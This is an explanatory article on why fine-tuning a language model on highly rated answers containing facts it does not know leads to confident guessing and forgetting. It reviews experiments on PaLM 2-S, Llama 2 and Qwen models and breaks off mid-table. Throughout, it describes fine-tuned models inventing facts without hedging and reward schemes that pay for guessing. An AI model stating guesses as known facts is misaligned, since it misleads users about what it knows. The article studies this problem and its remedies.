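# Fine-tuning a language model on highly rated answers that contain facts it does not know

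## What fine-tuning does and what it means for a model to know a fact

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers usually turn one into an assistant in stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict each next token in a very large text collection and picks up many facts. During supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to reproduce given answers to given prompts. People or other models have often selected these answers as correct and helpful, but a good answer can still contain a fact the model being trained never learned. Experiments since 2024 have found that training on such answers can make a model answer wrongly more often.

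### Pre-training, fine-tuning and the loss

The base model is the model after pre-training and before any fine-tuning. It continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model replies that the capital is Paris. Presumably it already had this fact and learned from fine-tuning to answer questions. The student is the model being fine-tuned, and the target answer is the answer it learns to reproduce.

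Training lowers a number, the loss, that measures how badly the model predicted the text in front of it. SFT uses the same loss as pre-training, as Lambert notes. For one token it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next: zero if that probability was 1, and larger the smaller it was. For a prompt x and a target answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the terms add up:

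loss = −[ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

In pre-training, every token adds to the loss. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers normally mask the prompt, so the model receives the question as input but only the answer tokens add to the loss.

Take the question "What is the capital of Toledo District?" Toledo is the southernmost district of Belize, and the target answer is "Punta Gorda". For simplicity let each word be one token, and let two students give the words these (invented) probabilities:

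| | Probability of "Punta" | Loss | Probability of "Gorda" after "Punta" | Loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Student B | 0.002 | 6.21 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 6.73 |

Nearly all of Student B's loss falls on "Punta", the word that requires knowing the fact. After that, "Gorda" is fairly easy to predict, because Punta Gorda is a place name that appears elsewhere (there is one in Florida).

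Each training step changes the parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its predictions, to make the target more probable next time. The upward push on a target token's raw score is proportional to one minus the token's probability. At "Punta", one minus the probability is 0.20 for Student A and 0.998 for Student B, so the push is about five times as large for Student B. The formula does not include whether the student already knew the fact or whether the target is true. If Student B favored Belmopan, the national capital, a training example that wrongly named Belmopan would have produced a much smaller loss.

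### Where target answers come from

People wrote many of the early training sets. Lambert says that soon after ChatGPT's release, human-written sets of as few as 10,000 examples gave the best results, but that large sets of model-written answers now work best on most tasks. Training on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation. Developers also commonly mix sources. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes using Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, models from two other developers, to write both the SFT tasks and the worked solutions.

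Developers then commonly select among the candidates by a quality score, which rates a prompt and its answer for correctness, helpfulness, depth or style. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling several answers to each request from the developers' strongest in-house models and judging them in pairs for its coding model. The method in *TCIA* (2025) keeps only the answer that a judging model rates highest. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes applying thresholds to such ratings and then filtering out refusals. That filter would also remove examples of abstention, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know".

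A stronger model is useful for writing target answers partly because it knows more than the student, but that extra knowledge also introduces facts the student does not know.

### Known and unknown facts

*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) points out that the pre-training objective does not guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact. Nobody can look up a fact inside the model as they could in a database, either. Researchers therefore define knowledge by behavior. A fact is known to a base model if the model can produce it when asked, on some stated test, and unknown otherwise.

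Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced a widely used test called SliCK in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* A base model may not try to answer a bare question, so they put four solved examples of the same kind before each question. They repeat this with ten different sets of examples. For each set, they generate one answer by always choosing the most probable token and 16 more with some randomness in the choice, for a total of 170 answers per question. If any of them is correct, the fact counts as known. SliCK also grades known facts by how reliably the right answer appears. By this test, 36% of their questions, all built from simple facts in the Wikidata database, were unknown to their base model, Google's PaLM 2-S.

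Suppose someone runs the test on Students A and B. Student A gives the correct answer, "Punta Gorda", most of the time, while Student B answers "Belmopan", "Belize City" and a few other places, but never "Punta Gorda" in 170 attempts. The training example is known to Student A and unknown to Student B, although the question, answer and quality score are identical. Nobody could tell from the example alone whether a model knows the fact.

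Real students differ in this way, and a difference in size alone can be enough to cause it. When Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned models from one family, T5, to answer trivia questions from memory, the version with 220 million parameters got 29.1% of the TriviaQA test questions right, and the version with 11 billion got 50.1%.

Whether a fact counts as known also depends on the test. The Toledo question comes from Gekhman and colleagues' data, where PaLM 2-S answered "Punta Gorda" after some sets of examples and "Belmopan" after others. Requiring only one correct answer in 170 is lenient, and a lucky guess could be enough when a question has few plausible answers, such as which country a town is in. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, in which the base model must recover a fact from at least two of five differently worded questions and contradict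 it on no more than two. A percentage of unknown facts in a data set therefore means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

Becker and colleagues also distinguish "known" from "supported". The student may never have learned a claim that evidence supports, or may consistently repeat one that is false. Fact-checking every sentence in a training set therefore doesn't show which of its claims the student knows.

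### Forgetting and guessing

In the broad sense, a hallucination is any fluent but false statement by a model. The term covers two kinds of harm that SFT can cause.

Suppose that after fine-tuning someone asks both students for the capital of Toledo District, and both answer "Belmopan" without hedging. Student A has forgotten an answer that its base model used to give. Student B is guessing, because it never had the answer. Their replies are identical, so we can distinguish forgetting from guessing only with a record of what each base model could do. The remedies also differ, since Student A needed training that left its knowledge usable, while the best reply Student B could have given was "I don't know".

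Forgetting here means that a model fails a question it used to get right, whatever the cause. Gekhman and colleagues observe that the fact may be gone from the model's parameters, or may still be there while the model outputs something else. They count both cases, so a learned habit of guessing could show up in the results as forgetting.

Papers on the subject define "hallucination" differently, so it helps to check their definitions before comparing their numbers. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) use the word only for wrong answers to questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, and explicitly exclude errors caused by gaps in pre-training. Becker and colleagues use it for any generated claim that contradicts real-world facts, regardless of what the base model knew.

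### What short and long answers can measure

Experiments on forgetting mostly rely on closed-book question answering, in which the model answers factual questions from its parameters alone, without documents or search. Roberts and colleagues introduced the term, comparing the task to a closed-book exam. Answers are usually scored by exact match with a reference answer, which takes little effort but marks some correct answers wrong. Roberts and colleagues checked by hand 150 answers that the automatic scorer had marked wrong, and found that only 62% truly were. In one case the model had given an actress's full name where the reference had "Kate Mulgrew". The problem was smaller in the 2024 experiments on PaLM 2-S, where 90 of 100 answers marked wrong really were.

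Accuracy on such questions can isolate forgetting with the right test design. Gekhman and colleagues made sure that no person, place or other entity in the training questions reappeared in the test. Facts that the base model lacked should then stay unknown after training, so when one fine-tuned model scores below another, the difference comes mostly from facts that the base model had. Kaplan and colleagues isolate forgetting more directly by testing only on held-out facts that the base model got right with every set of examples tried. However, accuracy doesn't distinguish a model that says "I don't know" from one that invents a birthplace, because both answers score zero, so guessing can increase considerably without changing the score.

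Guessing is easier to see in long answers, where a student has room to say much more than it knows. A single verdict of right or wrong is too coarse for these answers. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that the average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. It therefore breaks an answer into atomic claims, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information and that a person or a program can check separately. For example, "Punta Gorda, the capital of Toledo District, lies on the Caribbean coast" contains one claim about the town's status and another about its location.

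FActScore is the share of atomic claims in a long answer that a source supports, averaged over a model's answers. An answer with 20 claims, 15 of them supported by Wikipedia, scores 0.75. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, extracts the claims and then checks each one against the source. Every claim counts equally, however trivial. The measure also ignores omissions, as Min and colleagues acknowledge, so a model can raise its score by saying less. ChatGPT's score on short biographies fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

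Versions of FActScore treat abstention differently, which can change the score substantially. The original definition leaves out prompts that the model declined to answer, while Becker and colleagues count each refusal as a fully supported answer. One student model that they fine-tuned on rewritten target answers refused 252 of 500 requests for a biography and scored 76.4, but the evidence supported only 56.2% of the claims in the biographies it did write. The score of 76.4 therefore reflects the student's refusals as well as the accuracy of what it wrote.

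In the same experiment, Becker and colleagues used ordinary SFT to train the same base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the original target answers. The student refused only 4 of the 500 requests, and evidence supported 36.0% of what it said in the rest. The benchmark doesn't record which biographical facts the base model knew, so some of the errors may come from forgetting. But the student is certainly guessing a lot, since it almost never refuses and is mostly wrong.

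### The practical task

Building a training set is difficult because a highly rated answer teaches two things at once. Becker and colleagues write that a factual example shows the student how to answer and also requires it to produce particular claims. A well-made paragraph on Toledo District can teach Student B to address the question first, choose a sensible level of detail and stop when it has finished, which are all habits worth keeping. But the paragraph also teaches Student B to state the name of the capital without having known it.

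The task is to use highly rated answers to teach the student to answer well without training it to state what it does not know. Becker and colleagues call this knowledge alignment. Under their strict definition, the base model should know every claim in the target answer that the prompt does not supply. They include knowledge that the answer relies on but does not state, such as the three-line form that a student needs to know to write a haiku.

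The amount of material that fails that standard depends on the student and the data. Becker and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-4B-Base knew the claims in answers from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Of the claims that called for knowledge, 79.4% counted as known. Training on the remaining fifth or so would have taught the student to assert things it did not know. Answers in this collection often contain a dozen or more claims, so many must mix known and unknown ones. Removing every answer with an unknown claim would therefore discard a good deal that the student could safely have learned from.

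## The argument that copying a better-informed writer teaches guessing

The usual explanation for how fine-tuning leads to guessing predates the experiments on it. It comes from research on behavior cloning, or learning to act by copying a demonstrator's recorded actions. For example, a driving program can learn from recordings of human drivers. Supervised fine-tuning is behavior cloning in which the actions are tokens. Behavior cloning can go wrong when the demonstrator acts on information that the learner doesn't have.

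*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which an agent chooses a door each round. In a version with five doors, one always gives 1 point but opens only with a code that has to be found by trial and error. The other four open freely. One of these gives 2 points and the other three lose 2 points each, and the good door changes from round to round. A teacher who can see which door is good opens it every time. An agent that copies the teacher without seeing this picks one of the four at random and loses 1 point per round on average. The coded door, which corresponds to a language model answering "I don't know", is the best choice for anyone who can't tell which free door is good, but the agent never learns to use it because the teacher never needs it.

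The AI researcher Leo Gao applied the same reasoning to language models in a 2021 post, *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*. People who write demonstrations use knowledge that the model does not have. Gao argued that a model trained to copy them will in effect guess the missing information and then act as confidently as a person who had it.

### From the loss to the guess

The argument takes a few lines of probability. Let x be the prompt, y the answer, and h a fact that the writer knows and the student cannot get from the prompt or from its own parameters. The writer's answers follow the distribution P(y | x, h). The student has to use a single distribution, q(y | x), whatever h happens to be. Across the training data h takes different values with probability P(h | x), so the student meets each answer with frequency

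P(y | x) = Σₕ P(h | x) P(y | x, h)

P(y | x) is the average of the writer's behavior over all possible values of h. The student's expected loss is −Σ P(y | x) ln q(y | x), summed over all answers y. This equals the entropy of P(y | x), which the student cannot change, plus a measure of the mismatch between q and P that is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when q equals the average. Weihs and colleagues prove the equivalent result for agents and call it policy averaging.

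Drawing one answer from this average is the same as drawing a value of h at random and then writing what the writer would have written if that value were true. So the student will hedge only if a writer who knew h would have hedged.

It may seem odd to give h a probability at all, since a real person has only one birthplace. The average runs over questions that the student cannot tell apart. Suppose a training set asks for the birthplaces of 400 minor Belizean painters whose names mean nothing to the student. A hundred come from each of four towns: Dangriga, Corozal, San Ignacio and Punta Gorda. The writer knows them all and always answers in the form "She was born in Dangriga." If the student predicts the rest of the sentence perfectly, its average loss depends only on how it spreads its probability over the possible answers:

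| Student's probabilities | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.25 on each town | 1.39 |
| 0.70 on Dangriga, 0.10 on each other town | 1.82 |
| 0.125 on each town, 0.50 on "I don't know" | 2.08 |
| 1.00 on "I don't know" | infinite |

The student with the lowest loss names a town every time and is wrong three times in four. Putting any probability on "I don't know" would raise its loss, because the writer never wrote that. Always choosing the most probable answer would still produce a guess, since every candidate is a town.

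As in the Toledo District example, the loss is concentrated on the word that requires the fact. The student can learn "She was born in" almost perfectly, so the writer's confident tone is much easier to learn than the knowledge behind it.

### Calibrated probabilities, overconfident sentences

The student's probabilities are calibrated, since it gives each town a 25% chance and is right 25% of the time, but Gao is calling its behavior miscalibrated. The uncertainty is in the token probabilities, and the answer doesn't express it. A developer could detect it by asking the question twenty times and seeing that the answers vary. A user normally asks once and reads a sentence like "She was born in Corozal," with no sign of doubt.

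Longer answers add another problem, because the student continues from its own guess. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows the prize's location always opens the right box. A model built from records of the expert, but without access to the location, opens each box half the time, as the averaging result predicts. It then predicts with certainty that the box it opened holds the prize, because the opened box did in every record, although the correct probability is still one half.

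Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world. In the painter example, every writer who wrote "Dangriga" knew it was true. So once the student has written the word, the most probable continuation is text by someone who knows the painter comes from Dangriga, perhaps with a few lines about a childhood by the sea. One guess can therefore lead to several mutually consistent false claims.

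The mathematical remedy is to treat the model's own outputs as interventions, written do(a), which leave its beliefs about the hidden fact unchanged: P(h | do(a)) = P(h). Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, one of which pays much more often than the rest. In the three runs they show for each approach, a model that treated its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong arm twice, while a model that treated them as interventions found the best arm every time. The remedy removes only the false certainty that follows a guess, so the model in the box example still has to open a box at random. Both the guessing and the false certainty diminish when the context reveals the hidden fact, for instance when the user pastes in a biography of the painter.

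### Why the writer cannot place the abstentions

Some writers will say when they don't know an answer. Suppose the writer knows 90% of the painters' birthplaces and answers "I don't know" for the rest, and nothing in the prompts indicates which are which. A student that knows none of the birthplaces then minimizes its loss by abstaining on 10% of these questions and naming each of the four towns 22.5% of the time, so it abstains only as often as the writer did. A student that knew every birthplace would learn to withhold one answer in ten.

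The writer and the student probably lack some of the same facts, since both are likely to know less about obscure people, so copying the writer's abstentions may do some good. But those abstentions reflect what the writer doesn't know, and placing them correctly requires knowing what the student doesn't know. For the question about Toledo District, the best target is "Punta Gorda" for Student A and "I don't know" for Student B, so no writer can produce one answer that suits both.

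Gao considered the alternative of putting everything the writer knows into the prompt. This would work in theory, but too much of what people know is implicit for anyone to write it all down. If the writer leaves something out, the model also guesses without any indication that something is missing.

### The argument reaches ordinary fine-tuning

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument about language models in a 2023 lecture at Berkeley, which the news site The Decoder summarized. He described the base model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, or network of linked facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that turns this graph into answers. An example that asks for the genre of *Star Wars* teaches the model to give stored answers if the genre is already in the graph. But if the graph does not contain the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, an example with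 the correct answer, *Solo*, teaches the model to answer even when it lacks the fact. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model is trained on ChatGPT's answers, as many open models were at the time.

The averaging result leaves open the possibility of memorization. The student can tell the 400 painters apart by name, and with enough passes over the data it could memorize every birthplace and bring its loss close to zero. *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023), which restates and extends Schulman's argument, considers both memorization and generalization. Memorizing a painter's birthplace does no harm but achieves little, because developers want the student to answer questions outside the training set. If the student generalizes instead, it learns to answer new questions with something plausible.

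One reader who commented on the note objected that the argument seems to assume fine-tuning leaves the stored facts alone. Training that changes all of a model's parameters can add facts, much as pre-training does, and a model that has learned the facts is not lying when it states them. I think this objection shows that the argument is incomplete, because logic alone cannot settle how much a model will memorize in a given training run and how much it will generalize.

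Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, studied models of the kind that worried Schulman. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA base models on a broad mix of ChatGPT answers that users had posted online. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98% or 99%, and crowd workers rated about 70% of the outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, fell from 17 to 10 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 20 to 15 for the 13-billion-parameter one. ChatGPT scored 31.

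This is what we would expect if the student had learned the style without the knowledge, but it is weak evidence that the student learned to guess. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that the drop comes from a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmark, and an accuracy score does not distinguish invented answers from abstentions. When they trained instead on ChatGPT's answers to 6,000 questions resembling those in the benchmark, the scores rose to 22 and 27, although ChatGPT presumably knew some answers that LLaMA did not. They still endorse Schulman's conclusion that developers may want to keep new knowledge out of fine-tuning, and so avoid imitating better models.

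A cleaner comparison keeps the writer's ability fixed and changes only what the writer can see. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in mathematics in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model write answers with or without a correct solution in view, then fine-tuned the same model on 800 correct answers of one kind or the other. The model scored 54.8% on the 2024 AIME, a competition exam, before fine-tuning, 51.0% after training on the unaided answers, and 20.2% after training on the answers written with the solution in view.

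In a separate comparison on 100 problems, words such as "wait" and "maybe" appeared an average of 183 times in each unaided answer and 9 times in each aided one. The student had copied the confidence of a writer who could see the solution, but had no solution to look at during testing. The aided training answers were also about a sixth as long, so the student lost much of its working as well as its expressions of doubt. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, reports that giving the writer the same extra information can hurt models that reason at length but help ordinary instruction-tuned ones.

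### The case for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answer, a person or program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Schulman and Goldberg argue that this avoids the problem with imitation, because the scorer needs to know whether an answer is true but not what the student knows. A student that invents birthplaces will usually be wrong and score low, while the answers it does know will still score high.

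The condition for abstaining is simple. Let a correct answer earn c, a wrong one w and an abstention a, and let p be the student's chance of being right. Answering pays pc + (1 − p)w on average, which is more than abstaining pays when

p > (a − w) / (c − w)

If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, the student should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. It should therefore abstain on the painters, where its chance is 25%. Imitation provides no such threshold, because the loss depends only on what the writer wrote.

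For this to work, the student needs some internal signal of whether it knows the answer. Schulman thought that language models can estimate this, at least for simple questions. The scores also have to be right. If an abstention earns the same as a wrong answer, the threshold is zero and the student does best by always guessing. Vempala makes this point about post-training in general in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Schulman noted that the reward models of the time learned from rankings, which show that one answer is better than another but not by how much. Human raters may also reward whatever sounds convincing.

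Goldberg also points out that a model that never writes "I don't know" never earns a score for it, so training cannot reinforce that answer. Goldberg suggests starting with some supervised examples of abstention, then using reinforcement learning to teach the model when to abstain. Schulman divides the training in much the same way. Even then, the model may learn to abstain too often.

Goldberg's claims that the argument "provably holds" and that truthful answering requires reinforcement learning are too strong. The proof assumes that nobody knows what the student knows, but a developer can test the student before choosing the target answers. Another reader of the note pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, models hallucinated more after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning alone.

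### A direct test on Llama 2 7B

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the argument by changing only the training signal on questions that the base model could not answer well. They call such questions unfamiliar. Their hypothesis is that the student cannot easily learn the right answer to each one, so it lowers its loss by learning a single "blind guess" that serves for all of them:

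P_unf(y) = arg min over P of Σ L(P(y), sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the training signal for example i (a target answer or a reward function), and L is the loss. The question does not appear in the loss, so the same distribution P must be used for every unfamiliar question. In supervised fine-tuning, the best P is the frequency of each target answer among the unfamiliar examples. In the painter example, this is again 25% for each town. Kang and colleagues predicted that the student would fall back on this distribution when it met new unfamiliar questions.

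They first used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with options A to D. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the base model gave the right letter a probability below about 70%, and they made half of the training set unfamiliar. In one run, the target letters were spread evenly over A to D for all questions. In another, they were spread evenly only for familiar questions, while half of the unfamiliar questions had the target B and the other half C.

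Both models favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model from the even run moved toward 25% for each letter, and the other moved toward half B and half C, even when the right answer was A or D. B and C each made up only 37.5% of that model's whole training set, so its guesses appear to come from the unfamiliar examples in particular, as the hypothesis predicts.

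The next experiment, on TriviaQA, also tests the claim about misplaced abstentions. Kang and colleagues sampled 12 answers to each trivia question from the base model and counted the question as unfamiliar if more than 6 were wrong. (This is much stricter than SliCK.) They then trained on three versions of the data:

| Target answers | Behavior as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
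| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the true answer for the rest | More and more abstentions |
| The same number of "I don't know" targets, placed regardless of familiarity | No change in how often the model abstained |

The last two data sets contain the same number of abstentions, but the student learned when to abstain only from the one whose abstentions were matched to its knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning can evidently teach this, provided that someone first measures what the student knows.

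For reinforcement learning, Kang and colleagues compared two reward schemes that differ only in the reward for abstaining. On MMLU they added a fifth option, E, for abstention. A blind guess among the four real options is right a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75 under either scheme:

| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Expected reward of a blind guess | Better choice |
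|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −3 | −3 | −1.75 | Guess |
| +2 | −3 | 0 | −1.75 | Abstain |

When abstaining loses 3 points, a guess with any chance of success is worth making. When abstaining loses nothing, the model should answer only if it is more than 60% likely to be right. Accordingly, the models that lost points for abstaining increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions, while the others increasingly abstained. The same happened on TriviaQA. Kang and colleagues had first used supervised fine-tuning to make the models abstain 40% or 50% of the time, so the rewards could encourage or discourage abstaining, much as Goldberg had recommended.

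A reward model, which predicts the score an answer deserves, had the same weakness as the student. If the unfamiliar examples in its training data all had high scores, it gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general, true or false. A student trained with such a model could be rewarded for making things up.

Kang and colleagues therefore built what they call a conservative reward model. They trained it on answers sampled from Llama 2 7B itself, scored at +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. Where Llama lacked knowledge its answers were mostly wrong, so the reward model learned to give low scores to unfamiliar material. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on answers from GPT-3.5, which knows more. The average share of true facts in the final models' answers was:

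| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Book and film plots | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

The conservative model's answers contained at least as many true facts as the supervised model's and far fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the supervised model described a small yellow dog living with a boy named Jimmy. The conservative model described the show only as a series of short films featuring puppets.

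These experiments are good evidence that the targets on unfamiliar examples shape how a model guesses. But they cover one base model, fine-tuned for one task at a time, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not describe questions that are partly familiar. The experiments also used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters, so they do not show what happens when training changes every parameter. And the blind guess concerns questions the student could not answer to begin with, so it does not explain why a student would lose facts it already had. Other experiments suggest a different cause for that loss.

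## What controlled experiments on short answers found

To measure whether training on new facts makes a model forget facts it already knew, researchers need a test set of known facts and training sets that differ only in how much of their content is new to the model. Gekhman and colleagues built such an experiment in 2024, and much of the later work uses their data, their test of knowledge or both.

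### Changing only the share of new facts

The questions come from EntityQuestions, a public collection that turns Wikidata entries into short questions. An entry links a subject to an object through a relation, such as Toledo District to Punta Gorda through "capital". The collection covers 24 relations. Gekhman and colleagues drew 12 at random for training and ordinary testing, including place of birth, spouse and record label. They held back the other 12 to see whether any harm spread to different kinds of question, then dropped five that were too similar to the training relations, leaving seven. For example, a question about where someone died may draw on the same knowledge as one about where they were born.

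Every training set had 6,142 examples and the same mix of relations. Only the share of unknown facts varied, from none to all. Without the fixed mix, sets with more unknown facts would also have had more birthplaces, because 53% of the birthplaces were unknown to PaLM 2-S, compared with only 5% of the answers about which country a place is in.

Gekhman and colleagues decided against using invented facts, which no model could know. An invented birthplace for a real person may contradict what the model has learned, so training on it would test how the model handles corrections. Invented people would avoid that problem but leave out the most common case, in which the name appeared in the model's training data but the model doesn't know the detail.

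The researchers trained all of the model's parameters for 50 epochs, or passes through the training set, by which point the model reproduced every training answer. They also used early stopping, which meant keeping the version that scored best on a separate development set, usually from between the fifth and tenth epochs.

### The four SliCK categories

SliCK's 170 answers per question include ten greedy ones, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, and 160 sampled ones. The category depends on which of them are correct:

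| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example | PaLM 2-S's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Any result | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | Ernest Holmes every time |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct, some wrong | Any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | Greedy: Belmopan, Punta Gorda |
| WeaklyKnown | All wrong | At least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | Greedy: film director, actor. Sampled: musician, journalist |
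| Unknown | All wrong | All wrong | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | Greedy: Louisiana, New Mexico. Sampled: Washington, Texas |

The three known categories made up 24%, 23% and 17% of the questions, in the order of the table. In the Benedict example, exact-match scoring would have rejected even "Minnesota", the state that contains Hubbard County.

Labeling the whole collection took more than 15 million runs of the model, so Gekhman and colleagues tested whether a method that needs less computation would work. The method, P(True), was introduced by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022. It gives the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability of "true". Here the proposed answer was always correct, so a low probability should mean that the model doesn't know the fact.

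Fine-tuning could not teach the model the test answers, so if the model later answered a question labeled "unknown" correctly, the label was probably wrong. When SliCK and P(True) labeled the same share of questions unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered far more of the questions P(True) had labeled unknown than of those SliCK had. SliCK became less accurate with fewer than ten sets of solved examples. With all ten, no fine-tuned model in the single-category experiments answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

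The "known" labels are less reliable. WeaklyKnown facts count as known, but the same models answered at most 17.2% of them correctly, and usually under 15%. Some of these facts were probably labeled known because of a lucky guess, such as "journalist" for a person's occupation.

### Unknown facts do their harm once the model learns them

The model learned Unknown examples much more slowly than Known ones. At its best epoch, it reproduced most of the Known training answers and only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. As it learned the rest, it got worse at answering other questions. When half the training examples were Unknown, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best epoch to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

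A larger share of Unknown examples lowered test accuracy at every training length. The Unknown examples may have been harmful, or the model may have had less useful material, because each Unknown example takes the place of a Known one in a set of fixed size. To find out which, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the Unknown examples from each set and trained again on the rest. Accuracy should rise if the deleted examples had been harmful and stay the same if they had merely been useless.

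Deleting the Unknown examples from the fine-tuning set made almost no difference to accuracy at the best epoch. After 50 epochs, deleting them raised accuracy, and the gain was larger when the set had contained more of them. Models trained only on Known examples lost very little accuracy between their best epoch and the last, so training for longer did little harm by itself. An Unknown example seems to have little effect on accuracy until the model learns it. Learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower led to the same conclusions.

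The damage was greatest when all the training examples were Unknown. Test accuracy dropped from 37.5% at the best epoch to 25.8% after 50 epochs, and accuracy on HighlyKnown questions from 95.6% to 55.8%. The test set had 2,464 HighlyKnown questions, so the model answered about 980 fewer of them correctly, although the base model had answered them all correctly with every set of examples in its prompt.

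The study used only PaLM 2-S, largely because of the cost, but Kaplan and colleagues found the same late decline in three open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

There is some evidence that new facts can do harm earlier in training. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes a synthetic experiment in which a model learned about one set of individuals in pre-training and another in fine-tuning. Its accuracy on the original individuals collapsed within a few hundred training steps, when it had learned very little about the new ones. PaLM 2-S reached its best epoch after a similar number of steps (five to ten epochs of 48 steps each), but it still answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown questions correctly at that point, even when trained only on Unknown facts. Knowledge from a synthetic pre-training set may be more fragile, but neither experiment tests this.

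### How much harm to expect

Gekhman and colleagues summarized their measurements with a linear formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of Known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same fraction for Unknown examples. When fitted to test accuracy after every epoch for all the mixtures, the formula accounted for 86% of the variation. According to the formula, swapping a tenth of a fully learned training set from Known to Unknown lowers test accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points, with 0.7 from losing the Known examples and 0.8 from learning the Unknown ones (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding).

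For a fully learned set that is half Known and half Unknown, K and U are both 0.5, so the formula predicts 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15 = 36.4. We can compare this with the measured result, and do the same for a set that is entirely Unknown:

| Fully learned training set | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Half Known, half Unknown | 36.4% | 38.8% |
| All Unknown | 28.6% | 25.8% |

The formula predicts accuracy that is too low for the mixed set and too high for the Unknown one. Going from half to all Unknown examples lowered accuracy by 13 points, while the formula predicts a drop of about 8. A straight line summarizes the whole training process reasonably well, but after full training the harm seems to grow faster as the share of Known examples approaches zero.

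In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar curve with a different method. They invented people with four attributes each: birth year, death year, university and major. They continued pre-training Qwen2.5-1.5B on some of these biographies and withheld others, so they knew which facts were new to the model without having to test it. They then fine-tuned the model for three epochs.

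Replacing all the training facts of one type, such as majors, with unknown ones cut accuracy on known test facts of that type by more than half. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on the other three types and on real questions from EntityQuestions. The researchers next replaced between 5% and 100% of the facts of one type. When the remaining known facts of that type stayed in the training set, accuracy declined slowly at first and then sharply once unknown facts dominated. Without those known facts, accuracy fell severely even when only a small share of the facts was replaced.

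Known facts of the same type therefore protected the model. Even if only 5% of the facts in a training set are unknown, they may do considerable harm if they include every example of one type, such as drug doses. Dang and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated these tests with real facts from EntityQuestions, and they checked their key results on models with up to 32 billion parameters.

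### The best-known facts are not the best training data

The linear formula also treats all Known examples alike, which turns out to be wrong. It predicts 44.2% for any fully learned set of Known examples. Gekhman and colleagues trained separate models on 6,142 examples from each SliCK category, plus one on the natural mixture, and the results for the Known categories ranged from 35.4% to 43.2%:

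| Training examples | All test questions, best epoch | All test questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown, 50 epochs | MaybeKnown, 50 epochs | WeaklyKnown, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
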